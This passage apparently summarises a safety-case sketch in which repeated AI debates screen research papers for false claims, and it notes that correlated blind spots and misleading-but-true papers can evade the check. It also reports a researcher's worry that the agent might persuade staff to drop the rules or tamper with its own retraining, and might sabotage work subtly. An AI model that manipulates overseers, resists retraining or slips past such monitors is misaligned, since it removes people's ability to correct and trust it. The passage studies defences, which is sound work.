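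The company also checks each finished paper by training a separate version of the model to debate whether it contains false claims. It repeats the debate several times and uses the paper only if it passes every time. If each debate had an independent 80% chance of exposing a false paper, only about 0.03% of false papers would pass all five, but repetition wouldn't help if all five judges had the same blind spot. Buhl and colleagues accept that this check might miss a paper that misleads without making any false claims.

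In the forum discussion, one of the researchers called this final step the weakest part of the sketch. The agent might talk the staff out of following the rules, or interfere with its own retraining inside the datacentre. The researcher thought other safeguards could handle both dangers for a time, and that debate would be important for catching subtler sabotage.
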